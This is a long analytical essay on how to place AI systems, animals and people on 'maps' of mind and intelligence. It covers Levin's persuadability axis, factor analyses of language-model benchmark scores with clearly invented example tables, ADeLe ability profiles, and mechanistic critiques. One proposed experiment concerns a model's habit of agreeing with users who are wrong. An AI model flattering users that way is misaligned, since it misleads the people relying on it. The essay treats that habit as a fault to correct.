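Michael Levin, a biologist who co-wrote *Cognition spaces*, had earlier proposed a different way to decide where a system belongs. His *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) argues that philosophers cannot settle how much agency a system has by defining agency. People have to find out by experiment which way of dealing with the system lets them predict and control it best with the least effort and knowledge.

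Levin calls the resulting axis persuadability. Mechanical clocks are at one end, because they change their behaviour only if someone alters the hardware. Devices like thermostats come next, since an owner can change the target temperature without knowing how the thermostat reaches it. Animals are further along, because a trainer can reward them and leave the details of learning to the animal. Humans are at the far end, because a good argument can change their plans and values. Levin says that what a system is made of, and whether it evolved or was designed, doesn't determine its place on the axis.

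His example of efficiency is a pigeon that has to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. A scientist could in principle find the right neurons and control them one by one, but nobody alive is likely to see that done, whereas training the pigeon works now. By the same standard, there is no reason to say that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because no psychological theory predicts its behaviour better than basic thermodynamics does. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, a later article that uses the same axis, holds that overestimating a system's agency is no worse than underestimating it, since both mistakes make dealing with the system less effective.

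The approach can lead to experiments that people would not otherwise try. Biologists often assume that changing a gene regulatory network, a set of genes that switch one another on and off, requires altering the genes or their connections. Levin reports that when researchers treated models of these networks as possible learners and exposed them to combinations of stimuli, the models showed associative learning. He suggests that doctors might one day time drug doses to make use of this kind of memory. His axis has passed a test that the cognition spaces have not, because a guess about a system's position on it led to a new experiment that could have failed.

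A similar experiment on a language model might start with one habit, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. Four teams would try to change it. The first would find and edit the parts of the network responsible. The second would write a standing instruction that states the goal, much like setting a thermostat. The third would reward the model during training when it corrects a mistake, and the fourth would only explain to it in conversation why false agreement harms people. Each team would also have to predict how its version of the model would behave in new conversations.

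The organisers would then compare how often each version corrected mistakes in those conversations, how well the teams had predicted this, which other abilities had got worse, and how long the change lasted. They would weigh these results against the labour, computing and knowledge of the model's internals that each version required.

The fourth team would need a control, because Levin reserves the far end of the axis for systems that understand arguments and are moved by them, not systems that arguments merely trigger. Half of the trials should use a sound argument, and the other half a text of the same length and tone whose reasons don't support its conclusion. If both work equally well, the model is responding to a cue, and even if it replies fluently, it belongs with the trained animals at best.

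The answer would probably be more complicated than a single point. Developers train models to refuse certain dangerous requests however well a user argues, so training should work better than argument for changing that behaviour, and argument should fail. Argument may work very well for changing a model's choice of restaurant. The result also depends on who is asking, because a user with only a chat window cannot edit the network and conversation is that user's best tool by default. Levin accepts that such estimates depend on the observer and may change with new data. Other laboratories could still repeat the placement if the first one reported which behaviour it tested and which tools it allowed.

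The placement would not explain the behaviour either. Levin himself points out that people trained animals for thousands of years without knowing how brains work. If a tool works best on a system, that is a good reason to use it, but it doesn't explain what inside the system makes the tool work, or why nobody has found or built a mind of some other kind.

The two approaches can also place the same system very differently. *Cognition spaces* places a language model low on its agency axis because the model's survival doesn't depend on what it does. On Levin's axis, the same model could rank close to humans if sound arguments changed its behaviour and unsound ones did not.

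## Maps as measurements, and how to choose their axes

When two maps place the same language model so differently, a psychologist who designs mental tests would ask for a test that other people can give, a score on it, and a prediction that could turn out wrong. On this view, we should believe a map only if someone has measured the positions on it, and a figurative map is at best a list of things worth measuring.

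People who hold this view disagree mainly about how to choose the axes. Some derive them from a theory of intelligence, some extract them from patterns in test scores, and others ask experts to set a list of abilities before testing starts.

### An atlas of intelligence

In 2018, Bhatnagar and colleagues proposed an atlas with an inventory of minds, a catalogue of behavioural tests and a store of results, to which many laboratories would contribute. A user comparing a rat with a robot would pick tests that both had taken, and the software would draw the map. The team wanted to replace remarks about whether AI has reached "the level of the rat" with a comparison of the two, ability by ability.

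The proposal requires dimensions based on observation and neutral between hypotheses, so that people with rival theories can use the same data. Bhatnagar and colleagues accept that every measurement involves assumptions, and they want these stated explicitly. Users should be able to combine narrow skills into broad ones, split them up again, and plot behaviour against physical quantities such as computing effort. The inventory would cover single animals and programs, swarms, companies, and people with technological aids. It could also include aliens and fictional beings, though their positions could only be guesses.

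A harder requirement is measurement invariance, which means a test measures the same quality in the same way in every group that takes it. In a digit-span test of short-term memory, a person hears a string of digits and repeats it. A language model that receives the digits as text still has them in its input when it answers, so its perfect score may have nothing to do with memory in the human sense, even though it has the same unit as a person's score. Bhatnagar and colleagues hope an atlas would encourage people to design more universal tests, but collecting results in one place doesn't make them comparable.

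They also criticise charts that set human performance at 100% and express every program's score as a share of it. They call this a Ptolemaic model because it keeps humans at the centre. By 2018 programs could beat people at most video games, but they needed orders of magnitude more training data and computing power than a person, which a chart of final scores doesn't show.

The team surveyed researchers in AI, animal cognition, psychology, philosophy and design about its plan. Responses were generally positive, but the team did not regard approval as validation, so it concentrated on the more critical respondents' open comments to find omissions and duplications. It left the criticisms to a separate report on the survey. The 2018 paper mentions one addition prompted by the comments, maps of collective intelligence. The example plots two invented groups of five people by IQ and social sensitivity,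 and marks each group's average, highest and lowest values. How well a group works together may not match any of these values, so a measured map would need tests that each group takes together.

Bhatnagar and colleagues let the atlas's users choose its dimensions because researchers don't agree on which attributes matter most. This makes the atlas easier to share, but it leaves that disagreement unresolved.

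### Axes from theory

The philosopher Holger Lyre takes his axes from old problems in the philosophy of mind. Lyre (2020), in *The State Space of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from an objection by Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored table. The machine might talk like a person, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Lyre thinks the objection loses its force when a system has learned for itself, so he makes self-learning an axis. The chess computer Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second using knowledge that grandmasters had supplied, whereas the Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself.

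Another axis is generalisation, the range of problems a system can master. AlphaZero, a later program, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, so it lies further along this axis than AlphaGo.

Lyre's remaining topic is grounding, or what gives a system's symbols their meaning, and he divides it into three axes. The first is a symbol's role under a set of rules. A knight in chess gets its meaning this way, and a program can grasp that role without contact with the outside world. The second is causal connection, which the word "tree" also needs to have with trees. The third, social grounding, comes from Wittgenstein, who imagined a god creating a copy of part of England for two minutes. A man there makes the same marks as an English mathematician doing a sum. On Lyre's reading he isn't calculating, because no practice of mathematics surrounds him.

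Lyre then expands self-learning into six capacities, drawing partly on a comparison with living things and partly on organic computing, a branch of engineering that studies self-organising systems. The other five are self-repair, self-replication, self-exploration, self-explanation and self-consciousness. These six capacities, generalisation and the three kinds of grounding make up the space's ten dimensions.

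He leaves out speed and accuracy because a pocket calculator beats people at both without being intelligent. He also omits axes for memory, attention and language, arguing that they matter only to the extent that they contribute to the ten axes he includes.

Even if all these arguments succeed, they show only that certain qualities matter to intelligence. For a quality to serve as an axis, people must also be able to rank systems by it, and it must differ from the other axes. Lyre ranks apes above ravens and ravens above ants for grounding, but he offers no test and leaves the distances between them to later work. He calls the model a first draft and allows that functional and social grounding may merge into one axis, because a symbol's role can extend beyond the system to the people who use it. Self-replication is doubtful as an axis for a different reason. A computer worm that copies itself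 across a network would score highly on it, but few people would count this towards the worm's intelligence.

The model does suggest a claim that evidence could contradict. Lyre thinks there may be no AI system that generalises widely without also being self-learning or grounded to some extent. Language models seem to fit. They learn by predicting parts of a text from other parts, which counts as self-learning under Lyre's broad definition, and he says that text written by people gives translation programs an indirect grounding in the world. But almost anything trained on human writing would fit for the same reasons. For evidence to contradict the claim, Lyre would need to say how much grounding is enough to count and how to measure it.

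### Axes extracted from scores

Factor analysis is meant to let researchers avoid deciding in advance which abilities exist. Researchers use it to look for a few latent factors, unobserved quantities that would account for how many test scores vary together. Invented scores for four language models show how it works.

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Summarising | Translation | Spelling | Reading charts |
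|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 95 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 95 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 80 | 70 | 95 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 95 | 0 |

The analyst first subtracts each test's average from its scores. The average for algebra is 60, so A and B are 20 points above it and C and D are 20 below. Geometry gives the same pattern. For summarising and translation, A and C are 20 points above average and B and D are 20 below.

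The next step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. Algebra and geometry have a correlation of 1, since the models that do well on one do well on the other. The same holds for summarising and translation. The correlation between algebra and summarising is 0, so a model's algebra score doesn't help predict how well it will summarise.

The analyst then looks for the fewest factors that reproduce these correlations, and here two are enough. One has the value +1 for models A and B and −1 for C and D. The other is +1 for A and C and −1 for B and D. Each test also has a loading on each factor, which says how much the score changes when the factor rises by one. Algebra has a loading of 20 on the factor that separates A and B from the rest, and 0 on the other. In general, for a model *i*, a test *j* and two factors *f*₁ and *f*₂,

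score*ᵢⱼ* = average*ⱼ* + loading*ⱼ*₁ × *f*₁*ᵢ* + loading*ⱼ*₂ × *f*₂*ᵢ* + error*ᵢⱼ*

The error is zero in this tidy table, but real scores always have some. (Principal component analysis works in much the same way, but it does not set measurement error apart from the rest of the variation.)

Finally, the analyst names the factors. The calculation produces only numbers, so the analyst has to look at which tests load on a factor and decide to call it "maths" or "language".

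Spelling drops out of the analysis because all four models score 95. Subtracting the average leaves only zeros in that column, so there is no variation for a factor to explain. Chart reading, which none of the models can do, drops out for the same reason. Factor analysis therefore can't detect an ability that every model in the sample has or that every model lacks.

Adding one model can make a general ability reappear in the results. Suppose the analyst adds an older model, E, which scores 10 in both algebra and summarising, 0 in both geometry and translation, and 20 in spelling. Spelling scores now vary, and their correlation with algebra is about 0.75. The correlation between algebra and summarising rises from 0 to about 0.56. The analyst would probably report a strong general ability behind all the tests, but models A to D have not changed, and maths and language are still unrelated among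 them.

### Turning the axes

Factor analysis also does not determine the direction of the axes. For the four original models, the axes could be maths and language, or general level (half the sum of the two values) and lean towards maths (half the difference).

| Model | Maths | Language | General level | Lean towards maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| B | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
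| C | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Both pairs of axes reproduce every score. With maths and language, model B's algebra score is 60 + 20 × 1 = 80. With the other pair, it is 60 + 20 × (general level + lean) = 60 + 20 × (0 + 1) = 80. For summarising, the lean is subtracted, so B's score is 60 + 20 × (0 − 1) = 40, which is also correct.

The same holds for any positions and loadings. If the matrix F holds the models' positions and Λ holds the loadings, the scores minus their averages and errors are the product FΛ. For any matrix R that has an inverse, FΛ = (FR)(R⁻¹Λ), so multiplying the positions by R and the loadings by R⁻¹ leaves every predicted score unchanged. In the example, the new axes are the old ones rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled to keep the numbers round.

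A common convention is to choose the rotation in which each test depends mostly on a single factor. Analysts following it would choose maths and language here because those axes are easier to interpret. But the other pair fits the data equally well, so this choice is not evidence that maths and language exist as separate abilities inside the models.

### Three factors, one factor or two

Researchers who applied these methods to real language models found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. The models were mostly from 2020 to 2022 and included several versions of GPT-3. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. Together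 these accounted for 82% of the variation in scores.

Despite that figure, Burnell and colleagues call their fit statistics "somewhat poor", which they expected with so few models. The comparative fit index, for example, was 0.70, while analysts usually want about 0.95. A second, Bayesian analysis, which handles small samples better, found largely the same three factors. But it used the same 29 models, so it can't show that the factors would appear in other models.

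The reasoning factor depends heavily on two closely related versions of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. They score 3.58 and 3.11 for reasoning on the published scale, while the next-highest model scores 1.04. Together, they account for over three quarters of the variance in reasoning scores. A sample without them might have produced a different third factor, or none.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from the online repository Hugging Face, removed near-duplicates, and reported results for 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from the theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects.

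Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with roughly 0.45 to 0.50 for people. But the four expected abilities did not appear, because the statistical model for them gave impossible negative values. Ilić and Gignac wanted a fit index of at least 0.95, but a model with one factor reached 0.81 and a model with two reached 0.87. They then tried a model with a general factor behind all 12 tests, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests, which reached 0.98. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in human samples.

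Ilić's published analysis has a strong general factor and a weaker narrow one, though people often cite it as finding a single factor. This structure was chosen after others had failed on the same data, so its good fit is less impressive than a successful forecast would be. Larger subsamples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar results, but they came from the same initial collection.

Ilić and Gignac's disagreement with Burnell and colleagues is partly a matter of presentation. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension and reasoning factors correlate at 0.51, and an analyst who wanted a general factor could look for one behind all three of their factors. The two papers also label tests differently. Ilić and Gignac class HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, as fluid reasoning. Burnell and colleagues list it under domain knowledge in their table of tasks,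 and in their results it loads on comprehension.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) analyses the first version of a public leaderboard and concludes that the leaderboard seems to rank models on a single characteristic, something like general intelligence. A plain average of the scores gives nearly the same information, though it slightly overrates the weakest models or underrates the strongest.

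Greg Burnham, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in 2025, used principal component analysis and found two dimensions, which the title of his article calls "general capability" and "claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. They resemble general level and lean in the invented example. When every pair of tests is positively correlated, the first component gives every test a positive weight, so a general axis comes first whatever produced the correlations. Burnham's choice of "claudiness" is unusually frank, since he names the axis after a family of models and does not claim to have found an ability.

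### Whether the general factor is just size

Model E made a general factor appear because it was worse at everything. Many models in real samples are also worse at everything, often because they are small. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, that this effect is the main problem with applying factor analysis to language models. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A general factor has low construct validity if it is said to measure an ability but mostly tracks the number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

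Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters in 577 of their models. Squared, that means a straight line through size would account for about 29% of the variation in the general factor. A curve fits better, since the gains were steep up to about 10 billion parameters and gradual after that. Size clearly mattered, but the general factor in this sample reflected more than size. It may also have reflected the amount and quality of training, which can differ between models of equal size.

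Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model, in which an AI system's size influences its abilities, and those abilities produce its test scores, with some measurement error. He fitted it to the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of test results. He reports that it fits better for its complexity than ordinary factor analysis, and that it removes a dominant factor that looks like a stand-in for size. It also forecasts scores on unfamiliar tests better than methods based on observational scaling laws. The factors that remain once size is accounted for are better candidates for abilities, because they could not be inferred from the parameter count alone.

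### Axes fixed in advance

ADeLe is a method that rates tasks by how much of each of 18 abilities they demand. The ADeLe Team wants to give up extracting axes from scores, as factor analysis does. In an essay urging other AI researchers to adopt ADeLe, the team objects that factor analysis needs a stable population and a wide range of tests.

Human abilities have a stable structure, so factors from one generation of test-takers apply to the next. But AI developers keep releasing models with new abilities, and an ability can stop producing a factor because every model has acquired it. The models Ilić and Gignac tested answered an average of 18% of the questions correctly on a grade-school mathematics test. If all the models in a later sample solved nearly every question, the test would contribute as little as spelling does in the invented table.

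The same objection applies to indexes that put all models on one scale. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and test-taker ability together. The ADeLe Team points out that the scale depends on which models and tests are included, and these change every few months.

Psychologists spent decades assembling a broad set of tests for people. The ADeLe Team says that Burnham used mostly reasoning and maths tests, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that none of their tests involved spatial ability, which may have inflated the general factor. In the invented table, maths and language each account for half the variation in the four useful tests. If the analyst added six more maths tests with the same pattern, maths would account for 80%, even though the models would be no better at maths.

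Test names can also mislead. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with the abilities that the benchmarks demand according to the team's own ratings. At most 40% of the abilities on either list were on both, and for nine of the benchmarks none were. The ratings could be wrong, but the result is a reason not to name a factor after the titles of the tests that load on it.

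The team also makes a weaker argument, that researchers can't consistently hold both that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their performance is jagged, meaning very good at some things and bad at others of similar difficulty. It's a mistake to treat the number of factors as the number of abilities, because factors describe how models differ, and jaggedness can be something they share. All four models in the table are very jagged, since they spell almost perfectly and fail completely at reading charts, yet the analysis finds only two factors.

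### Who assigns the levels

Other groups have chosen their axes before testing. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human cognitive ability into about 16 broad kinds. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published AI capability indicators in June 2025. Google DeepMind published a cognitive framework for measuring progress towards general AI in March 2026. The ADeLe Team, which competes with all three, describes them briefly.

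| Framework | Where the axes come from | What gives a system its level |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory | a calculation that turns the categories into a percentage |
| OECD | a taxonomy of its own | the judgement of experts |
| Google DeepMind | a different theoretical taxonomy | no general scale, according to the ADeLe Team |
| ADeLe | 18 abilities defined by experts | the system's results on tasks with rated demands |

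In the ADeLe Team's sense, a general scale gives tasks and systems levels that keep their meaning when the set of models changes. The team thinks neither Hendrycks's framework nor Google DeepMind's has such a scale, though it considers DeepMind's better grounded.

The OECD's placements are closest to a figurative map, because experts assign each system a level and no formula connects the level to test results. The indicators would still pass the repeatability test if several panels rated the same systems independently and agreed. The ADeLe Team grants that the OECD's approach is simpler and may suit policymakers. ADeLe also uses expert judgement, but earlier, when experts write the rules for rating tasks. A model's results then determine its level, so an expert's high opinion of the model cannot raise it.

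Hendrycks's axes depend on factor analysis more than they seem to, because psychologists developed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory behind them by analysing people's test scores. Like factor analysis, the theory could therefore leave out abilities that nearly all adults share but an AI system might lack. For example, nearly every adult knows that a cup is still there when a cloth covers it, so this knowledge hardly varies between adults and can't form a factor.

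The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice of taxonomy matters little if researchers then build models that predict performance and keep the dimensions that turn out to be relevant. Its own list of 18 abilities would then be a starting point, and another team might do as well with different axes. This approach is sensible for forecasting, but it means that good forecasts would not show that these 18 abilities are the real components of intelligence.

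### Whether "principled" can mean more than "predictive"

Gray, Gray and Wegner's 2007 survey of how people perceive minds produced two axes, whereas Weisman and colleagues found three in 2017. A different list of questions is enough to change the number of axes.

Suppose respondents say whether an adult, a dog, a robot and a stone can feel hunger and make plans. They credit the adult and the dog with hunger, and the adult and the robot with planning. These answers need two axes. If the questionnaire also asks about pride, and respondents ascribe it only to the adult, the answers need a third axis, even though nobody's opinion of dogs or robots has changed. This is because no weighted sum of hunger and planning gives the adult one score and the other three a different, shared score. The example shows only that the choice of questions can change the number of axes. The surveys of 2007 and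 2017 may have differed for other reasons as well, such as the beings they asked about or the method of analysis.

Some researchers would say better questions should eventually lead to the right axes. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish two positions on this. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity measurable in every system. Pluralists hold that it consists of diverse, context-dependent capacities that no universal measure covers.

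A wide range of model sizes would produce a strong general factor, and adding a single weak model to the invented table also produced one, so the strong general factor in language models doesn't prove the realists right. The three factors Burnell and colleagues found don't prove the pluralists right either, because they depend on 27 tasks, and the reasoning factor depends largely on two models.

A pluralist would naturally choose axes for a purpose. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes should look at the language axis. Models B and C have the same general level, but C scores 80 for summarising and B only 40. If there is room for only one number, the best one depends on the purpose.

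When a map uses two numbers, we can no longer choose between these pairs of axes by how well they predict. Maths and language give exactly the same forecasts as general level and lean. If "principled" means only "predicts well for a stated purpose", both pairs are equally principled, and so is every other rotation of the axes.

Axes can have virtues that a single set of forecasts doesn't reveal, and one of them is stability. If the same axes keep appearing in new generations of models, with new tests and different analysts, they are less likely to be a product of one sample. The record so far is not encouraging, since different studies have found one, two or three factors.

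Axes can also differ in how well they do on the intervention test. Suppose extra training in maths raises model D's algebra score from 40 to 80 and its geometry score from 30 to 70, and leaves its other scores unchanged. D moves along only the maths axis in the first pair, but along both axes in the second, where its general level rises from −1 to 0 and its lean from 0 to +1. If many kinds of training changed maths or language separately, that would be a reason to prefer those axes, even though both pairs predict the scores equally well. If training nearly always raised all the scores together, general level would be the better axis.

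Burnell and colleagues found a hint that training models to follow instructions affects reasoning and language modelling differently. Models trained this way tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). But these were different models from different companies, and the two InstructGPT versions that dominate the reasoning scale are both very large as well as trained to follow instructions. A fairer test would be to give copies of one model different kinds of training and check which scores change together.

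## The sceptical case: coordinates summarise, mechanisms explain

Even if other laboratories reproduced the placements on a measured map, and its axes forecast new scores well, a sceptic would deny that the map explains anything. Sceptics have several arguments for this, and defenders of maps can answer some much better than others.

### Failing for lack of ability

ADeLe, which rates tasks by the abilities they demand, is a natural target for sceptics because its developers claim that it explains as well as predicts. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) imagine a system with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 of them. They predict that the system will fail, explain the failure by saying that its second ability is too low, and call such explanations causal.

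To see what is wrong with this, consider how a system gets its 2. A language model first rates every question in a large collection on each demand, following written rules. For any one ability, the researchers keep the questions on which no other demand is higher, and work out how often the system answers correctly at each level. They then fit an S-shaped curve, which in its usual form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

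Here d is the level the question demands, k is the steepness of the curve, and a is the ability, the level at which the system succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an estimated ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, based on about 3,800 of the 16,108 questions. If k is 1.5, the system in the example should succeed about 82% of the time at level 1 of its second ability, 50% at level 2 and 5% at level 4.

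An ability of 2 therefore means that the system usually fails questions that demand much more than 2. Saying that it failed a level-4 question because its ability is 2 sounds like saying that it failed a hard question because it fails hard questions. In *Latent variables*, the psychometrician Denny Borsboom (2009) quotes B. F. Skinner on the danger of such explanations. Skinner thought that people are in trouble once they have turned the adjective "able" into the noun "ability".

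The charge that the forecast merely restates a failure is fair if the researchers used that same failure to fit the curve. It is weaker for a new question that was rated by reading it rather than by counting who gets it wrong. The system might pass, which would make the forecast wrong in a way that a restatement could not be.

The profile also contains information that a single score would lose. The system's abilities average 2.25 and the task's demands average only 1.25, so anyone comparing averages would predict success. From the profile, one can predict that the system will fail, that it would usually pass if the task's second demand were cut from 4 to 1, and that improving its third ability would make no difference.

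Researchers can check the prediction about the easier task by rewriting the question. Predictions about a change in ability are harder to check, because the only sign that the second ability has risen is that the system answers more questions of that kind correctly. The profile shows a developer which results need to improve, but not what to change in the model.

Still, an ability may have effects even if its measurement is circular. A lorry 4 metres high will hit a bridge with 3 metres of clearance, and its height explains the crash. Without a tape measure, the owner might be able to estimate the lorry's height only from the bridges it had hit, but height would still be the cause of the crashes. Defenders of ability profiles have no equivalent of the tape measure, because they lack a way to detect an ability without looking at test results. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in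 *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, admit that most latent factors in psychology have the same problem, and they regard it as a difficulty for every causal account of measurement.

This defence doesn't apply to axes from principal component analysis. A position on such an axis is a weighted sum of scores, and Borsboom (2006) points out that the sum depends on the scores, not the reverse. Burnham's "claudiness" can't cause a model's maths score, because it is calculated partly from that score. Factor analysis does include the hypothesis that something unobserved produces the scores, though a good fit doesn't prove it.

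### Differences between models and changes within one

An axis can reliably separate models without corresponding to anything that operates inside any one of them. Borsboom and his co-authors make this argument about people. Psychologists find general intelligence by comparing people, so their data support the claim that Einstein scores higher than John because he is more intelligent, which is a claim about the difference between two people. The data don't show that intelligence was a force at work in Einstein's head, without which he could not have come up with E = mc².

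Borsboom and colleagues show what is missing by describing Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the item, holds the numbers in memory, tries some rules, sees that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but not intelligence as a further step. Two equally intelligent people may also fail the same test item for different reasons, one because he forgets patterns and the other because he can't imagine shapes rotating.

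Invented scores show how this could mislead someone who works with AI models.

| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 20 | 30 |
| Model Q | 40 | 50 |
| Model R | 60 | 70 |
| Model S | 80 | 90 |
| R after extra training on code | 70 | 60 |
| R after still more | 80 | 50 |

Across the four original models, coding and writing rise together perfectly, so an analyst would find a single factor. But when R's coding reaches 80, its writing falls to 50, whereas someone who took that factor to be a cause inside R would expect its writing to reach 90, as in model S. Both patterns could be genuine. Perhaps the developers of the better models spent more on training of every kind, while extra training on code overwrites some of what R had learned about prose.

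Researchers who look only at differences between individuals may never notice that the individuals have different internal structures. Borsboom and colleagues report simulations by Molenaar and others in which some individuals had one factor, some had two, and so on. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the differences between individuals extremely well, even when most of them did not have that structure.

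Height doesn't have this problem, because a change within one person has the same effect as a difference between two. Platform shoes would let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller person. Borsboom and colleagues call such a quality locally homogeneous, and find it embarrassing that psychologists can't say with confidence whether intelligence or the main personality traits qualify.

AI researchers are in a better position than psychologists to find out. Suppose that models at a certain level get a question right 70% of the time. Each model might have a 70% chance, or seven models in ten might always succeed while the other three always fail. To distinguish these cases in people, a psychologist would have to ask the same person repeatedly and wipe their memory each time. An engineer can ask a language model the question in a hundred new conversations. The engineer can also make many copies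 of R, train each one differently, and see whether the copies vary along the same axes as the original four models.

Zhou and colleagues can partly answer the population argument because they estimate each model's abilities from that model's results alone, so adding or removing P, Q and S would not alter R's profile. But their fitted curve describes how R's success varies across questions, not how it would vary if R changed. Training could improve one of R's abilities at the expense of another, and nobody could tell this from R's original profile.

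A customer may not need to know. A company that replaces R with S gets better coding and better writing, and Borsboom and colleagues accept that a difference in a latent factor can cause a difference in scores between individuals. Borsboom's *What is causal about individual differences?* discusses Weinberger's 2015 argument that a latent factor can be a cause only if it works within individuals. If Weinberger is right, the single factor in the table is not a cause even for the customer's purposes, and whatever S's developers did differently explains the improvement.

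### Parts and what they do

The philosopher Carl Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) distinguishes models that explain from phenomenal models, which only reproduce what a system does. Ptolemy's system of circles can predict where the planets will appear in the night sky, but nobody thinks it explains why they move. For Craver, an explanation of how something works has to describe its real parts, what they do and how they are organised, which takes more than identifying a cause.

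His main example is the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve cell. Scientists can use them to derive electrical features of many kinds of neuron in many species. But Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained the impulse, because they didn't know how the cell's membrane changed to let more current through. The explanation came later, when researchers identified the channels in the membrane, worked out their structure, and found that blocking them altered the impulse.

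Craver also warns about filler terms, words like "encode" or "process" that stand in for an activity nobody has described. "Reasoning" is a filler term if it labels an axis and nobody knows what a model does when it reasons. A mechanist would explain a model's addition error by tracing the components that do the adding, and would look at the training data to explain how the model came to have them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability, the study of such components, as a search for falsifiable, causal-mechanistic explanations of neural networks.

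Craver insists on mechanisms because people who understand a system's parts can say what will happen when conditions change. He cites experiments by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees used a stick to get a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of seven learned to avoid the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless, they kept avoiding it. People who know only that certain positions in mind space have gone with good performance could make a similar mistake when developers start building models in a new way.

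So far, mechanists can offer few such explanations for the abilities on most maps. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes the results as fragmentary. Researchers have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, and addition, but not for reasoning as a whole. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds only partial explanations of processes simpler than high-level abilities, although it considers the research indispensable. The lack of mechanistic explanations is a reason to be patient with maps, but it doesn't make maps explanatory.

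The better reply is that some explanations hold at a coarser level, whatever the parts are. In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Weiskopf (2011) argues that models of cognition can meet the standards of good explanation without being mechanistic. Suppose two language models with very different circuits can each keep track of eight items in a story but go wrong at nine. Either can track twenty if it can write notes as it reads. The limit of eight explains both why the models fail and why notes help. A description of one model's circuits would not apply to the other, and its detail might obscure the limit they share.

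*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) applies Craver's distinction to language models used to study human language. It makes the related point that if models with different designs and training data consistently behave alike, the shared behaviour is less likely to be an accident of one design.

Craver accepts that higher-level explanations exist but objects that they answer fewer questions about what would happen if things were different. Someone who knows only the limit of eight can't say whether longer training would raise it or whether it would apply in another language.

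A map could pass the intervention test and still not satisfy Craver. Snell's law relates the angle at which light enters glass to the angle at which it bends, and changing one changes the other, but Craver says the law doesn't explain why light bends. Similarly, an ability profile might correctly show how performance changes when a task gets harder or a model gets better, without showing why. It would then explain a particular failure about as well as Snell's law explains why a particular beam came out where it did. Such a profile would be useful to an engineer, but it would explain less than the word "explanatory" in the ADeLe paper's title might suggest.

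### Which system a dot stands for

All of these arguments assume there is one thing to place on a map. A language model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, don't produce an answer without a prompt. The same weights may also run inside a harness that manages the model's context and tools, and the harness can change the model's scores considerably. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* accordingly distinguishes a language model from a language model system, which is software that contains one.

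Instructions and earlier conversation matter too. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tests how models behave over long dialogues, and what it scores is a combination of model, persona and history. In its notation, slightly simplified, a response is

r = f_θ(p, h, x)

where θ stands for the weights, p for an instruction to adopt a persona, h for the dialogue so far and x for the new question. A dot with only a model's name on it fixes θ and leaves p and h unstated. Leaving out the persona instruction doesn't remove the difficulty, because *The Assistant Axis* (2026) treats the default assistant persona as one position among others.

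Suppose three models score 50, 55 and 60 with their usual settings, but a different persona or harness can move any of these scores by 20 points. The models' order on the map then depends more on the settings than on the models themselves, so a reader who compares their positions is mostly comparing choices made by whoever ran the tests.

One reply is that the mapmaker should say which system the map describes. A hospital buying a medical assistant needs to know the position of the finished product, including its harness and standing instructions. A security team worried about theft of the weights needs to know the highest position anyone could reach with them. These positions can differ without contradiction because they describe different systems.

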